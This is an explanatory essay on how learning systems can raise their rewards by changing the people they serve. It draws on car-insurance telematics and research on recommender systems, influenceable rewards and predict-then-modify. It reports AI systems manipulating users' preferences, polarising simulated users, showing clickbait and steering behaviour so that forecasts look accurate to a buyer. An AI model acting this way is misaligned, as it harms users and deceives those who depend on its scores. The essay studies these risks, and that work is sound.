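# When AI systems meet their objectives by reshaping the behavior of the people they serve

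## What does it mean for a system to reach its target by changing people?

Many AI systems try to raise a number that depends on how people respond to them. A recommender system, the software that picks which posts or videos each user sees, may aim for clicks or viewing time. A chatbot may learn from users' ratings of its answers. Such a system can raise its number by giving people more of what they already want, or by changing what they do or want. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, worry about this because they can't tell from the number alone which happened.

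Car insurance has the same problem, and its effects are easy to count. Suppose an insurer with 1,000 customers wants fewer claims. (All figures here are invented.) Half the customers are careful drivers, who make 4 claims a year per 100 drivers. The other half are riskier and make 16. The company pays 100 claims a year, or 10 per 100 drivers, at $5,000 each. It starts recording how its customers drive, adjusts its prices to match, and a year later finds that an average it tracks has fallen. At least four different things could have happened.

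The company's prices may match drivers' risk better. Everyone used to pay $500 a year toward claims, but a careful driver cost the company $200 on average and a riskier one $800, so every price was off by $300. The recordings let the company tell the two groups apart and charge each driver their group's average cost, which cuts the average pricing error from $300 to zero. The company still pays 100 claims, and nobody drives differently.

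Safer drivers may join. If 500 careful drivers leave rival companies for the discount, the insurer has 1,500 customers and 120 claims, and its average drops from 10 claims per 100 drivers to 8. The roads are no safer, since the newcomers drove just as carefully when another company insured them. The average would also fall if some of the riskier drivers left because of their new prices.

The original 1,000 customers may instead change how they drive. If each becomes a fifth less likely to make a claim, the company pays 80 claims a year, down from 100. The average is again 8, but this time the other 20 claims no longer happen.

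Or the recorded score may improve without the driving getting any safer. Insurers need such scores because claims are rare. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) gives a figure for one large US insurer that works out to about one liability claim per driver in ten years. Hard braking happens far more often, so an insurer can learn something about a driver from it within months. But a driver who brakes hard 10 times in 100 miles can add 25 miles of slow laps around the block and lower the rate to 8 per 100 miles, while the commute remains as dangerous as before. When Tesla introduced a Safety Score to decide which owners could test its driver-assistance software, Vice's *Tesla Rolls Out Janky Safety Score for Beta Testing Wannabes* quoted a driver who was raising his score by driving extra laps and by not braking for a cyclist who had crossed against the light.

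A score can also rise this way without any trickery. Tesla's *Safety Score* currently counts miles that the car drives itself, under supervision, as a perfect 100 in a combined score. Someone whose own driving earns 80 and who lets the car drive half the miles gets 90. That person may well be safer overall, but the ten extra points aren't evidence that they drive better themselves.

Real programmes mix these routes. NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), a summary of Jin and Vasserman's work, describes three of them in one programme: people drove more safely, safer drivers signed up, and prices moved closer to each driver's risk.

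### Objectives, rewards and preferences

An objective is the goal that designers set for a system. The reward is a number that represents this goal, and training aims to make it as high as possible. Reinforcement learning does this by trial and error. The system observes a situation, takes an action and receives some reward. It then adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to make actions that led to more reward more likely. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) gives the standard formulation, in which the system learns the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards over time, with later rewards discounted. An action can therefore lead to more reward by changing later situations. For a system that plays the board game Go, the situation is the position on the board, but for one that runs a social media feed, it includes the user.

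Hard braking is a proxy measure, a recorded quantity that stands in for the thing that matters, in this case crashes. Clicks are a proxy for interest. A proxy may track the real aim well until somebody tries to improve the proxy itself. This is usually called Goodhart's law, which Vice quotes in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A learning system can weaken the link between a proxy and its aim even if no user games the proxy. In August 2026, Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* reported a study of the social network X, whose feed algorithm treated outrage as interest.

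Changing what a person does is also different from changing what they prefer. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) defines a preference broadly, as any mental process, deliberate or automatic, that produces a liking or disliking for something. A driver may brake gently for a discount without caring any more about safety than before. One rough test is to remove the discount and see whether the gentle braking continues. In an experiment described in *Can Telematics Improve Driving Style* (Cevolini, Morotti and colleagues, 2024), young drivers sped less while they were paid to do so and sped more again once the payments stopped. The money seems to have changed their behavior without much changing their preferences.

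Behavior and preferences are hard to separate, however. Franklin and colleagues point out that preferences shape behavior, but that behavior often comes first and new preferences develop from it. People also tend to prefer what they find easy, and practice makes things easier. A driver who is paid to brake gently for six months could come to dislike hard braking.

A computer system cannot observe people's preferences directly. It can record their choices, from which economists infer "revealed" preferences, but choices depend on what is on offer. It can also ask people for their "stated" preferences, but the answers depend on honesty and on the wording of the question. Recommender companies rely largely on choices because stated ratings, according to Franklin and colleagues, predict behavior less well. As a result, a user whose tastes have shifted and a user who clicks out of boredom can leave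 identical records.

### Russell's click-maximising feed

The best-known statement of this worry in AI alignment comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Russell considers a social media algorithm whose objective is to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item the feed shows. The algorithm can do this by showing items the user likes, but Russell argues that it does better still if it can "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". On this account, people with more extreme political views are easier to predict, so a feed that moves people toward the extremes gets more clicks, even if nobody intends that effect.

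Suppose a user is equally likely to want football, cooking or politics on any given evening, and clicks only on that evening's subject. A feed that shows one item and cannot tell which subject the user wants will get a click one time in three. If the same user comes to want politics nine evenings out of ten, a feed that always shows politics will get a click nine times in ten. The click rate rises because the user has become more predictable, even though the system is no better at predicting what people want.

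Each of the insurer's four routes has a counterpart here. A feed can match items more closely to users' existing tastes. Users who dislike the feed can leave, which raises the click rate among those who remain. The same users can start to click more, whether or not their preferences change. A headline that withholds the one interesting fact can get clicks that readers later regret. Russell's claim is about users whose preferences change, which is the hardest of these effects to demonstrate.

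Russell's book goes further than its evidence on how much real feeds do this, listing the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes the passage and accepts the reasoning for a sufficiently sophisticated system, but doubts that it described existing ones. The post argues that making people more predictable is hard, and that any gain would be too small to notice beside the simpler gain from showing people what they already like. It also distinguishes changing people's preferences from giving them information. A feed that introduces someone to a new video channel may get many later clicks, but the person may simply have found something that suited them all along. Russell was more cautious in an interview with the World Economic Forum. Asked how AI drives polarisation, Russell replied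 that "we actually don't know the answer", because the social media companies hold the data.

Even with the data, the causes are hard to separate. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) lists three explanations for a recommender that performs better over time: it has learned about its users, the users have changed, or it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, say it is impossible to know whether a system serves people well or has altered them until it appears to. That is too strong as a general rule. A researcher can partly answer the question with a comparison group and an outcome that the system does not itself score, and car insurance offers both.

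### From sign-up to renewal price

The price of usage-based car insurance depends on records of the customer's driving. NAIC's *Telematics*, a briefing from the association of US state insurance regulators, dates the first American programmes to the late 1990s, when they offered discounts linked to mileage. Insurers now also record when and how people drive, using a plug-in device, the car's own electronics or a phone app.

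The programme Jin and Vasserman studied ran at a large, unnamed US insurer, and their data cover 2012 to 2016. A new customer decides whether to join before seeing the prices for different levels of cover. The company explains which habits count against a driver (high mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking) but not exactly how they affect the discount. Joining brings an immediate discount, 4.6% on average, regardless of how the person then drives. A device arrives by mail within a week. The driver plugs it in and has until the end of the fifth month to record about 100 to 150 days of driving.

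Drivers start getting feedback immediately. The device beeps when it registers a penalised event, the company can send text messages or app notifications, and drivers can see key figures for each trip online. When monitoring ends, the company reduces the record to a single score and uses it to set the renewal price. The average monitored driver received an extra discount of 7%, or about $27 on the average six-month liability premium of $380. A bad enough score led to a surcharge. The adjustment carries over to later renewals, after the recording has stopped.

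Progressive's *Snapshot Program Details* define a hard brake as slowing by about seven miles per hour or more within a second. Snapshot also counts fast starts, minutes of driving, weekend trips between midnight and 4 a.m., how regular a driver's trips are and, in the phone app, handheld phone use. In its newest version, customers who use the device or app share data for as long as they hold the policy, and their driving in each period can change the next period's price.

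The app that Cevolini and colleagues analysed grades every trip from 0 to 100 on phone use, speeding, risky manoeuvres and driving conditions such as night or rush hour. It then averages these scores using weights that the insurer sets. Two insurers with identical recordings could therefore rank the same two drivers in opposite order.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

These programmes are a good test of how people respond to a score because both sides have money at stake and, most usefully, accidents are recorded separately from the score. The programmes are also large. Insurance-Canada.ca (2026) gives an industry analyst's estimate of 20.2 million such policies in North America and 13.8 million in Europe at the end of 2024, and JD Power's *Digital Becomes the New Front Door for Auto Insurance Shopping* (2026) reports that 20% of US auto insurance customers have usage-based policies.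 In the programme Jin and Vasserman studied, the monitoring data did not affect how drivers reported claims or how the company handled them, so the researchers could check whether drivers with better scores had fewer accidents. A similar check is harder with a feed, where clicks are often both the target and the only evidence. The device was also removed after the first policy period, so the researchers could compare the same person with and without monitoring, and use drivers who never joined as a comparison group.

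But the scoring rule in such a programme does not learn from the driver it scores. Tesla's published formula predicts collisions per million miles by multiplying a base rate by one factor for each kind of risky driving, then converts the result to a score out of 100. One additional point of hard braking raises the predicted collisions by about 26% and lowers a perfect score to about 95. Tesla fitted these numbers to more than 26.5 billion miles of driving, and they don't change until it issues a new version. Regulation also slows changes, because many US states must approve a new rating plan before an insurer can use it, according to NAIC, and the insurer usually has to file supporting statistics. A reinforcement learning system could instead try different messages and discounts on each driver and keep whatever changed the score.

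Insurers learn and improve their programmes over time, but people choose each change. For example, Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* records that an earlier formula left out hard braking at yellow lights that the car had detected. Penalizing that braking would have given drivers a reason to run the light. Insurance data can therefore show how much people change their driving when it is scored, and how easily a new mix of customers can be mistaken for better driving, but not whether a learning system would discover such influence by itself.

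The insurer's aim is also unusually close to that of its customers, since most drivers would rather not crash, whoever is paying. The attempt to change their driving is fairly open. NAIC's *Understanding Usage-Based Insurance*, a consumer guide, suggests that people ask themselves before joining whether they are willing to drive differently for a discount. Russell's feed has neither the shared aim nor the openness, since its users gain nothing from becoming easier to predict and nobody asks them beforehand. Whether these two features are enough to make influence legitimate depends on how one defines manipulation.

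## Why would a system learn to change its users when nobody asked it to?

Unlike car insurers, who deliberately try to change how people drive, a reinforcement learner can come to change people without anyone deciding that it should, because doing so leads to more reward.

### The user as part of the environment

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process, which has states, actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. Many versions also have a discount factor, γ, which sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.9, a click ten steps from now counts about a third as much as a click now.

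*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes how designers of news and social media recommenders define the state, actions and reward. The state is a record of how recent recommendations did, such as the number of clicks in each category over the last hour, six hours and day. An action shows the user an item, and the reward comes from clicks or likes. The user is not listed among these parts, but whether an item gets a click depends on who sees it. Mathematically, the user is therefore part of the transition function, just as gravity is for a robot learning to walk.

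Nothing the robot does changes gravity, but what people read can change their interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one because they like politics and the other because their friends are in the cover photos. The system has identical records for both, yet the student who likes politics is more likely to click on an article about federal politics next. So the next click depends partly on the user's actual interests, which the record leaves out and the system's earlier choices can alter.

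Suppose early in training, while the system is still trying things out, some users happen to see several angry political posts in a row and then click more on politics for the rest of the week. The learning rule gives the angry posts some of the credit for those later clicks, so the system shows such posts more often. To do this, the system needs only a record in which some choices tend to come before more clicks, not a theory of the user's mind.

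Designers can't avoid the problem by removing the user's behavior from the state. As Kasirzadeh and Evans point out, a system with no record of how users responded to its recommendations could not learn which ones work.

### Rewards that change with the person

An ordinary Markov decision process has one fixed reward function. That suits a board game, where a win is always a win, but it hides the fact that a person may judge the same recommendation differently next year. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, therefore define a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which has five parts:

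- a set of states, s, which describe the world outside the person
- a set of cognitive states, θ, each of which covers everything that affects how the person evaluates what the system does, including preferences, beliefs and emotions
- a set of actions, a
- a transition function, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of the next state and the next cognitive state together
- a family of reward functions, R(s, a, s′; θ), one for each cognitive state.

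The transition function is joint because one action can change both the world and the person at once. With a family of reward functions, the same event can have different values for different versions of that person.

A cognitive state includes more than preferences. Carroll and colleagues treat a person's reward function as whatever a good learning technique would infer from that person's feedback at that moment. Such techniques also pick up hunger, mood and false beliefs. Someone who has just eaten breakfast and turns down a second one may seem to have a new reward function, although few people would say their preferences had changed.

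With several reward functions in play, the designer has to settle which one scores each step. A feed trained on clicks settles it by default, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Its total over a horizon of H steps is

R(s₀, a₀, s₁; θ₀) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂; θ₁) + … + R(s at H−1, a at H−1, s at H; θ at H−1).

Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward, one of eight objectives they compare. The problem comes from the subscript on θ, which means that θ can change over time. If the system's actions affect θ, they also affect how the user will score what it does later.

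### What counts as influence

People change without any help from AI. A teenager's taste in music will be different in five years whichever app plays it. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare a policy with a do-nothing baseline, a policy that never acts. Let a θ-path be the sequence of cognitive states that a person goes through. A policy π influences the person if

P(θ-path | π) ≠ P(θ-path | do nothing),

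that is, if it makes some way of developing more or less likely than it would have been otherwise.

An objective creates an influence incentive if this inequality holds for every policy that scores best on it. If even one of those policies left the person to develop as they would have anyway, a system could reach the top score without influencing anybody.

Neither definition implies that the influence is bad. A language tutor whose students come to enjoy Portuguese has influenced them, and may have been designed to. The definitions also cover side effects. Suppose an objective rewards a system only for acting as randomly as possible. Its random actions may still push people in some direction, and under Carroll and colleagues' definition, that is an influence incentive, even though the system gains nothing from the change. Kasirzadeh and Evans use a narrower idea, which requires the change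 in the user to help raise the reward. The broader definition is more cautious because it includes changes that a system causes by accident.

The baseline is hard to define because doing nothing could mean an empty screen, a feed in order of posting, or no app at all. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the baseline because a feed ranked by upvotes would probably show it, and they admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. The problem is easier in car insurance, since many drivers never join a monitoring programme.

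### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system chooses at each step between doing nothing and showing a man named Bob conspiracy theories. Bob starts out disliking them. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more, and if the system stops, he goes back to disliking them.

The first exposure scores −100 because the original Bob rates it, and every later exposure scores +100 because the influenced Bob does. Carroll and colleagues give the payoff for doing nothing in an appendix example, about a tired woman and an AI personal trainer, that they describe as mathematically identical. In that example, leaving the woman alone earns 10 per step.

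| Steps counted (H) | Total if the system does nothing | Total if it influences every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

A system that counts payoffs over only one or two steps does best by leaving Bob alone, but over three or more it does best by turning him into a conspiracy theorist and keeping him that way. This doesn't depend on the exact payoff for doing nothing. If that payoff were 0, the two options would tie over two steps, and influencing Bob would still be better over three. A system with no fixed end and a discount factor γ would also do best by influencing him whenever γ is above 0.55, and designers often set γ much closer to 1.

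Neither version of Bob would give the four steps a total of 200. The original Bob would score four exposures at −400, and the influenced Bob would score them at +400. Real-time reward comes to 200 because it adds one score of −100 from the original Bob to three scores of +100 from the influenced Bob.

Bob might rate the first exposure far below −100 if he knew what was coming, but a lower rating would only delay the result, provided the later rewards stay the same. If he rated it at −1,000, influencing him would start to yield more total reward at 13 steps instead of 3. Carroll and colleagues add that if the original Bob could raise his numbers to block the change, the influenced Bob could raise his to protect it, and neither would have a reason to stop.

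Influencing a person can score best even when they would rather be left alone both before and after. In another of their examples, the original person gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. Once influenced, the person gives 25 for being left alone and 20 for being influenced, so the preference is still five points. But over two steps, leaving the person alone scores 10, while influencing them once and then stopping scores 0 + 25 = 25. The gain comes entirely from the person giving higher scores after being influenced. A chatbot trained on user ratings would have this incentive if some way of talking made people rate everything more highly.

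### Theorem 1

Bob's case depends on chosen numbers, so Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result for a simple class of problems. In these problems, the person has only two possible cognitive states, θᴬ at the start and θᴮ after influence. Each action has only one possible outcome. The person can reach θᴮ only if the system takes a particular influencing action in a situation it can reach. After that, the person can never return to θᴬ.

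Write r̄(π, s, θ) for the average real-time reward per step that a policy π earns in the long run, starting from situation s and cognitive state θ. Let s₀ be the starting situation and sᴮ the situation right after the influencing action. Theorem 1 requires some policy π for which

r̄(π, sᴮ, θᴮ) − max r̄(πᴬ, s₀, θᴬ) > ε,

where ε is a positive number and the maximum covers every policy πᴬ that never influences the person. Real-time reward then creates an influence incentive for every sufficiently long horizon. In words, if the changed person can bring in a higher average reward than the unchanged person ever could, a system that counts enough steps will score best by changing them.

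The proof relies on the fact that a one-time loss of reward matters less the longer the system runs. Reaching the point of influence takes a fixed number of steps and may lose the system a fixed amount of reward. After that, the influencing policy gains at least ε more reward per step on average. An advantage of 1 per step makes up a loss of 1,000 in about 1,000 steps, and a loss of 10,000 in about 10,000.

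Bob falls just outside the theorem because he goes back to his old self when the system stops. The same arithmetic still applies to him, because the system can keep showing him conspiracy theories and get 100 per step instead of 10.

The result depends mostly on the condition on long-run averages, and mathematics can't show whether that condition holds for real people. For Russell's feed, which supposedly moves users toward political extremes, it would mean that a person with extreme views clicks more over the long run than the same person would on a feed well matched to their existing tastes. That may be true of some people but not others. The theorem also doesn't specify how long the horizon has to be. If changing a user raises total clicks only after a million recommendations, a system that counts clicks over just a hundred has no incentive to do it.

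### Why a shorter horizon is no cure

Even if long horizons create the incentive to influence people, shortening them isn't a simple fix, as another example from Carroll and colleagues shows. The system earns a reward of 1 per step for leaving the person alone. If it influences them, it loses 10 in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on until it starts to lose reward again.

With a horizon of 1 step, the system cannot bring about the change. From 2 to 5 steps it can, but it has too little time to make up for the initial loss. From 6 to 15 steps, influence scores best. At 6 steps, for example, it scores 10, while leaving the person alone scores 6. From 16 steps on, the later losses outweigh the gains, and leaving the person alone scores best again. A longer horizon therefore favors influence by making more kinds of it possible and giving it time to make up for the initial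 loss, but it also works against influence by including the later losses in the total.

Insurers face the same trade-off when they pay for devices and introductory discounts now, hoping for fewer claims later. A company that considered only this month's accounts would not spend that money.

Clickbait is a form of influence that brings in reward immediately. In Carroll and colleagues' version, a system can show ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait brings in more reward at first, but it leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations, and they then give less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trusting user gives a reward of 10 for news and 15 for clickbait, while a disillusioned user gives 2 for either. A system that counts only the next step's reward shows clickbait, since 15 is more than 10. Over two steps, starting with clickbait earns 17, while showing news and then clickbait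 earns 25. A system that counts two steps therefore plans to show clickbait only at the last step, because it doesn't count any reward lost after that. If it makes a new two-step plan after every item, it never reaches the last step of a plan and keeps showing news.

According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait, and the test succeeded. They also describe how a longer horizon could make addicting users the best-scoring strategy. Getting someone addicted to an app takes many steps, so a system that counts only one step cannot learn to do it.

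It isn't always clear how long a system's horizon is, either. Carroll and colleagues discuss the recommender that YouTube described in 2016, which chose videos by predicting how long the user's whole session would last. That prediction includes whatever the user watches afterwards, which depends partly on what the system will recommend. Each time the company retrains the predictor on data from the latest version, the estimates reflect that version's recommendations, and the system picks the video with the best new estimate. Repeating these steps is a standard way of solving a reinforcement learning problem. Carroll and colleagues argue that, if the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the same policy as one built to plan ahead, even though it chooses one video at a time. Real platforms have imperfect predictions, changing users and extra filters, which may weaken the effect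 by an unknown amount.

### Learners that were supposed to ignore the future

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether a short-sighted learner stays short-sighted. Auto-induced distributional shift happens when an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs, as a recommender does when it changes who its users are or what they like.

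One test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should maximize only the current round's reward and defect. With ordinary training, it almost always defected.

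They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate. A learner that had been cooperating was benefiting from its earlier moves, so it scored better when the learners were compared, and the procedure copied it. None of the learners gave any weight to future rewards, but selection among them had the same effect as if they had. In a similar test on a prediction task, some populations learned to make a worse prediction now because it made a later one easier.

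This could also happen without copying. Q-learning, a common algorithm, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even with no population and a discount factor of zero. An agent that cooperates in one round has usually cooperated in the round before, so the algorithm credited cooperation with rewards that the previous move had earned.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site with several types of user. Each type has a level of interest in each topic and a level of loyalty to the site. At every step a user arrives and a small neural network picks the top article. Loyal types arrive more often. Seeing an article on a topic always raises that user type's interest in the topic, while loyalty rises or falls depending on how much the user type likes the top article. The network is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks.

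The site can become more predictable because the same people change or because different people show up. Over 20 trials, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner. It also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster, and it changed their interests more overall. Within a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated the site.

The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so its existence proves nothing about real readers. The comparison between training methods is informative because the users and the measure of success were the same in both versions. Population-based training caused more drift than ordinary training among learners that were more than 60% accurate, and less drift among those below that level.

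### A simulated recommender that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans studied how a learner behaves when it has a long horizon. Their recommender shows a simulated user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each user has a probability of clicking on articles from each type of source. For example, a "strong left" user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. The recommender receives one point per click, and the discount factor is 0.999, so the thirtieth click counts almost as much as the first.

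The simulation has one rule for how users change. When left-wing or right-wing users see an article from the opposite side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media sometimes increased polarisation. They capped the click probabilities at 75%.

A rough calculation shows how many clicks the learner could gain by changing the user's behavior. The paper gives only an average increase for the effect, so the calculation assumes that each right-wing article multiplies a left-wing user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by 1.2. Four right-wing articles would then raise the strong left user's chance from 40% to the 75% ceiling. Showing four right-wing articles followed by 26 left-wing ones would get about 20 clicks, compared with about 12 for 30 left-wing articles in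 a row.

The researchers trained a Q-learning algorithm on five users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and ran it 10,000 times with each. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing how they responded to centrist and left-wing articles. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing articles to users who were now more left-wing. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists cannot become polarised in this simulation, and the system showed them what they already liked. It used the same strategy with partisan users it had not been trained on.

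In the middle phase, the system showed a left-wing user a long run of right-wing articles, even though it had already found out what the user liked. A system that only matched existing tastes would not have done this. The right-wing articles lost clicks in the short term, but the system made up for them later because the user had changed.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a simpler recommender, which picks sources at random for the first ten articles and then sticks with whichever source has done best. It earned similar rewards, but it also polarises people, by accident. About three of its ten random articles would come from the side opposite a partisan user, which under the assumption above is enough to raise the strong left user's clicks from 40% to about 69%. The result is therefore weak evidence for their interpretation, which is that safer policies can do about as well and the learner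 settled on the polarising one anyway. A better comparison would have been a system that never showed opposing articles once it had identified the user's side. The paper shows that a learner can find and use a way of changing people if the simulation contains one, but it is less clear how much reward the learner gains by doing so.

### An incentive is not an ability

This doesn't show that a real system would succeed in changing people. An influence incentive describes the best possible policy, and actual systems may fall well short of it. Real users are harder to influence than five sets of probabilities, they see thousands of other things in a week, and the reward for changing them may arrive months later, mixed with the effects of everything else.

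Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behavior "present" if the behavior would improve performance, "revealed" if the learner would pick it up given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the learner actually does it. Kasirzadeh and Evans likewise distinguish between user tampering that is possible to learn and tampering that a trained system exploits. To count as exploiting it, a system must make at least one recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences.

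They reply that ability can change while the objective stays the same. In the toy news site, the extra drift appeared only among stronger learners, though the goal was the same. A company that found no influence in a weak version would have learned little about the next one. The prisoner's dilemma tests show that a routine change to the training procedure can have the same effect, even when the designers believe they have ruled out long-term planning. Some influence also requires very little ability. Clickbait takes only one step, as does flattering a user who is about to rate an answer.

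This reply is a convincing reason not to treat a system's weakness as a safety feature, but it is less convincing as a prediction. More capable learners also get better at matching people's tastes, which may leave less to gain from changing those tastes. And a simulation that gives the system a way to change users can't show how often such opportunities exist outside it. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues considered it an open question whether reinforcement learning recommenders in actual use had discovered harmful ways to influence users over the long term.

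## How can changing people make a prediction look more accurate?

A learning system can gain from changing people even when it is rewarded for accuracy rather than clicks. A prediction error is the difference between a forecast and what someone does. A company would normally reduce that error by learning more about people, but it can also do so by changing their behavior to match the forecast. Krueger and colleagues scored their toy news site only on how well it predicted clicks, and its simulated users still changed.

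*How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) describes a process called predict-then-modify. A company forecasts what each user will do at a later time and doesn't change those forecasts afterward. Until that time comes, it monitors the users and pushes their behavior toward the forecasts. Then it measures the error, which the pushing can reduce even though the forecasting model stays the same.

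A company that sells forecasts has a reason to change people's behavior to match them. Shmueli and Tafti have in mind internet platforms whose business customers, such as advertisers, insurers and political consultants, will pay more for forecasts that look accurate.

### A sale of driver risk scores

In a fictitious case, a ride-sharing or social media platform wants to sell risk scores to a car insurer. The two companies agree to measure risk by how often drivers use the app while driving, and to forecast it seven days ahead. The insurer wants proof before it pays, so the platform picks a sample of drivers and gives the insurer forecasts from a model it has already trained. During the week, the platform changes the number and type of notifications each driver gets, and how it delivers them. After seven days, it compares the drivers' recorded app use with the forecasts, and the insurer decides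 whether to buy.

In an invented example, the platform forecasts 30 uses per 100 miles for a driver who would naturally have 20. The error is 10, and the squared error is 100. Extra notifications bring the driver up to 28, so the error falls to 2 and the squared error to 4. The platform still has no better estimate of how this driver behaves without the extra notifications.

A reinforcement learning system could choose the notifications if its reward rose as each driver's app use approached the fixed forecast. Shmueli and Tafti think a team might set up such a reward maliciously, short-sightedly or by mistake. A mistake seems less likely here than with a click-maximising feed, because someone has to give the notification system the old forecasts as its target. A mistake is easier to imagine if one system both makes the forecasts and chooses what users see.

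### What steering does to the error

Statisticians usually split the expected squared error of a forecast into three parts. Let x be what the company knows about a driver, y the driver's actual app use, f(x) the true average for drivers with those characteristics, and f̂(x) the trained model's forecast. Then

E[(y − f̂(x))²] = σ² + (f(x) − E[f̂(x)])² + Var(f̂(x)).

The first term, σ², is noise, the variation among drivers who look identical in the data. The second is the square of the bias, which is the gap between the true average and the average forecast the method would give across many training samples. The third term, variance, measures how much the forecast would change from one training sample to another. Data scientists try to reduce the error by improving f̂, and they treat y as unaffected by the forecast.

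Shmueli and Tafti borrow the do-operator from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to describe a company that acts on y. Heavy phone users may attract more notifications, so a correlation between notifications and phone use doesn't show that one causes the other. The notation do(B) means the platform deliberately sets its own behavior B, here the notifications, so any resulting difference in app use is an effect of B. The modified outcome, ỹ, is what the driver does under do(B). The platform doesn't control ỹ directly, since the driver still decides whether to pick up the phone.

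The average difference between ỹ and y for drivers with the same x is the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE. The expected squared error becomes

E[(ỹ − f̂(x))²] = σ̃² + (CATE + Bias)² + Var(f̂(x)),

where σ̃² is the noise that remains under steering. In the example, the bias is 20 − 30 = −10 and the CATE is 28 − 20 = 8, so the middle term is (8 − 10)² = 4. Any push between 0 and 20 would reduce this term, and a push of exactly 10 would remove it. A push of 25 would take the driver to 45 and raise it to 225.

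Steering can also reduce the noise. Suppose noise adds 25 to the squared error and variance adds 9. The push then lowers the total from 134 to 38. If the platform also tailors its notifications so that similar drivers behave more alike, and this cuts the noise to 9, the total falls to 22. The variance stays at 9 because it depends only on how the company trained the model.

Steering therefore often improves the apparent accuracy of the worst models the most. It can hide a large bias, but if a model has almost no bias, steering helps only by making drivers' behavior less varied. High variance is harder to hide because the platform would be pushing drivers toward predictions that would have been different with another training sample.

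### What happens after the sale

The insurer pays for a model whose squared error appears to be 4. The model's forecasts for drivers outside the sample, whose notifications nobody has adjusted, have a squared error of 100 again. The insurer therefore charges a driver who is really a 20 as if they were a 30.

The insurer would struggle to discover this beforehand. It can't calculate the natural error from the reported one without knowing the bias, the effect of the steering and both noise terms. Shmueli and Tafti add that a routine A/B test, which randomly splits users into two groups and treats them differently, is unlikely to help, because both groups would include steered drivers and the effect of steering would cancel out in the comparison. The insurer could ask for the model's error from before the steering, but it would have to trust the platform's answer.

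The platform could instead keep steering drivers after the sale. The forecasts would stay accurate, but the driver in the example would use the app 40% more than they otherwise would, and the insurer would pay for any extra crashes. The insurer wanted the scores so it could avoid or price risk, but the platform would be adding to that risk.

Shmueli and Tafti write that the strategy turns high-risk predictions into "high-risk realities". This is true of drivers whose forecasts are too high. But a driver who would naturally have 40 uses and whose forecast is 30 would get fewer distractions and probably drive more safely. Shmueli and Tafti's illustration includes drivers who become less risky when steered, so average risk doesn't necessarily rise. The danger is that the objective gives safety no weight, so the platform will distract a driver whenever that makes a forecast come true. Shmueli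 and Tafti also describe a platform that sells crime forecasts and nudges people with high scores toward crime.

In predict-then-modify, the platform keeps its prediction and changes people's behavior. Drivers who game a score instead alter the data about themselves to get a more favorable prediction, as when someone drives slow laps to dilute their hard braking.

Ordinary targeting also changes behavior, but its purpose is to improve an outcome, even if the forecast becomes less accurate. A company tries a discount or a warning on some customers, predicts who else would respond well, and then treats those people. Suppose the insurer warns the driver with a forecast of 30, and the driver's app use falls from 20 to 10. The roads are safer, but the squared error rises from 100 to 400. A system rewarded for accuracy would learn not to send that warning.

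### Forecasts that alter what they forecast

The platform in this story makes a forecast and then steers people by separate means. Often the forecast alone changes the outcome, because somebody acts on it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of these cases. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Acting on a forecast can also make it wrong. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and fill it up.

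The theory also covers gaming, because people who change their data in response to a model change what the model has to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, cautions against treating performative prediction as Goodhart's law under a new name. Unlike a measure that has become a target, a performative forecast may work better because people respond to it.

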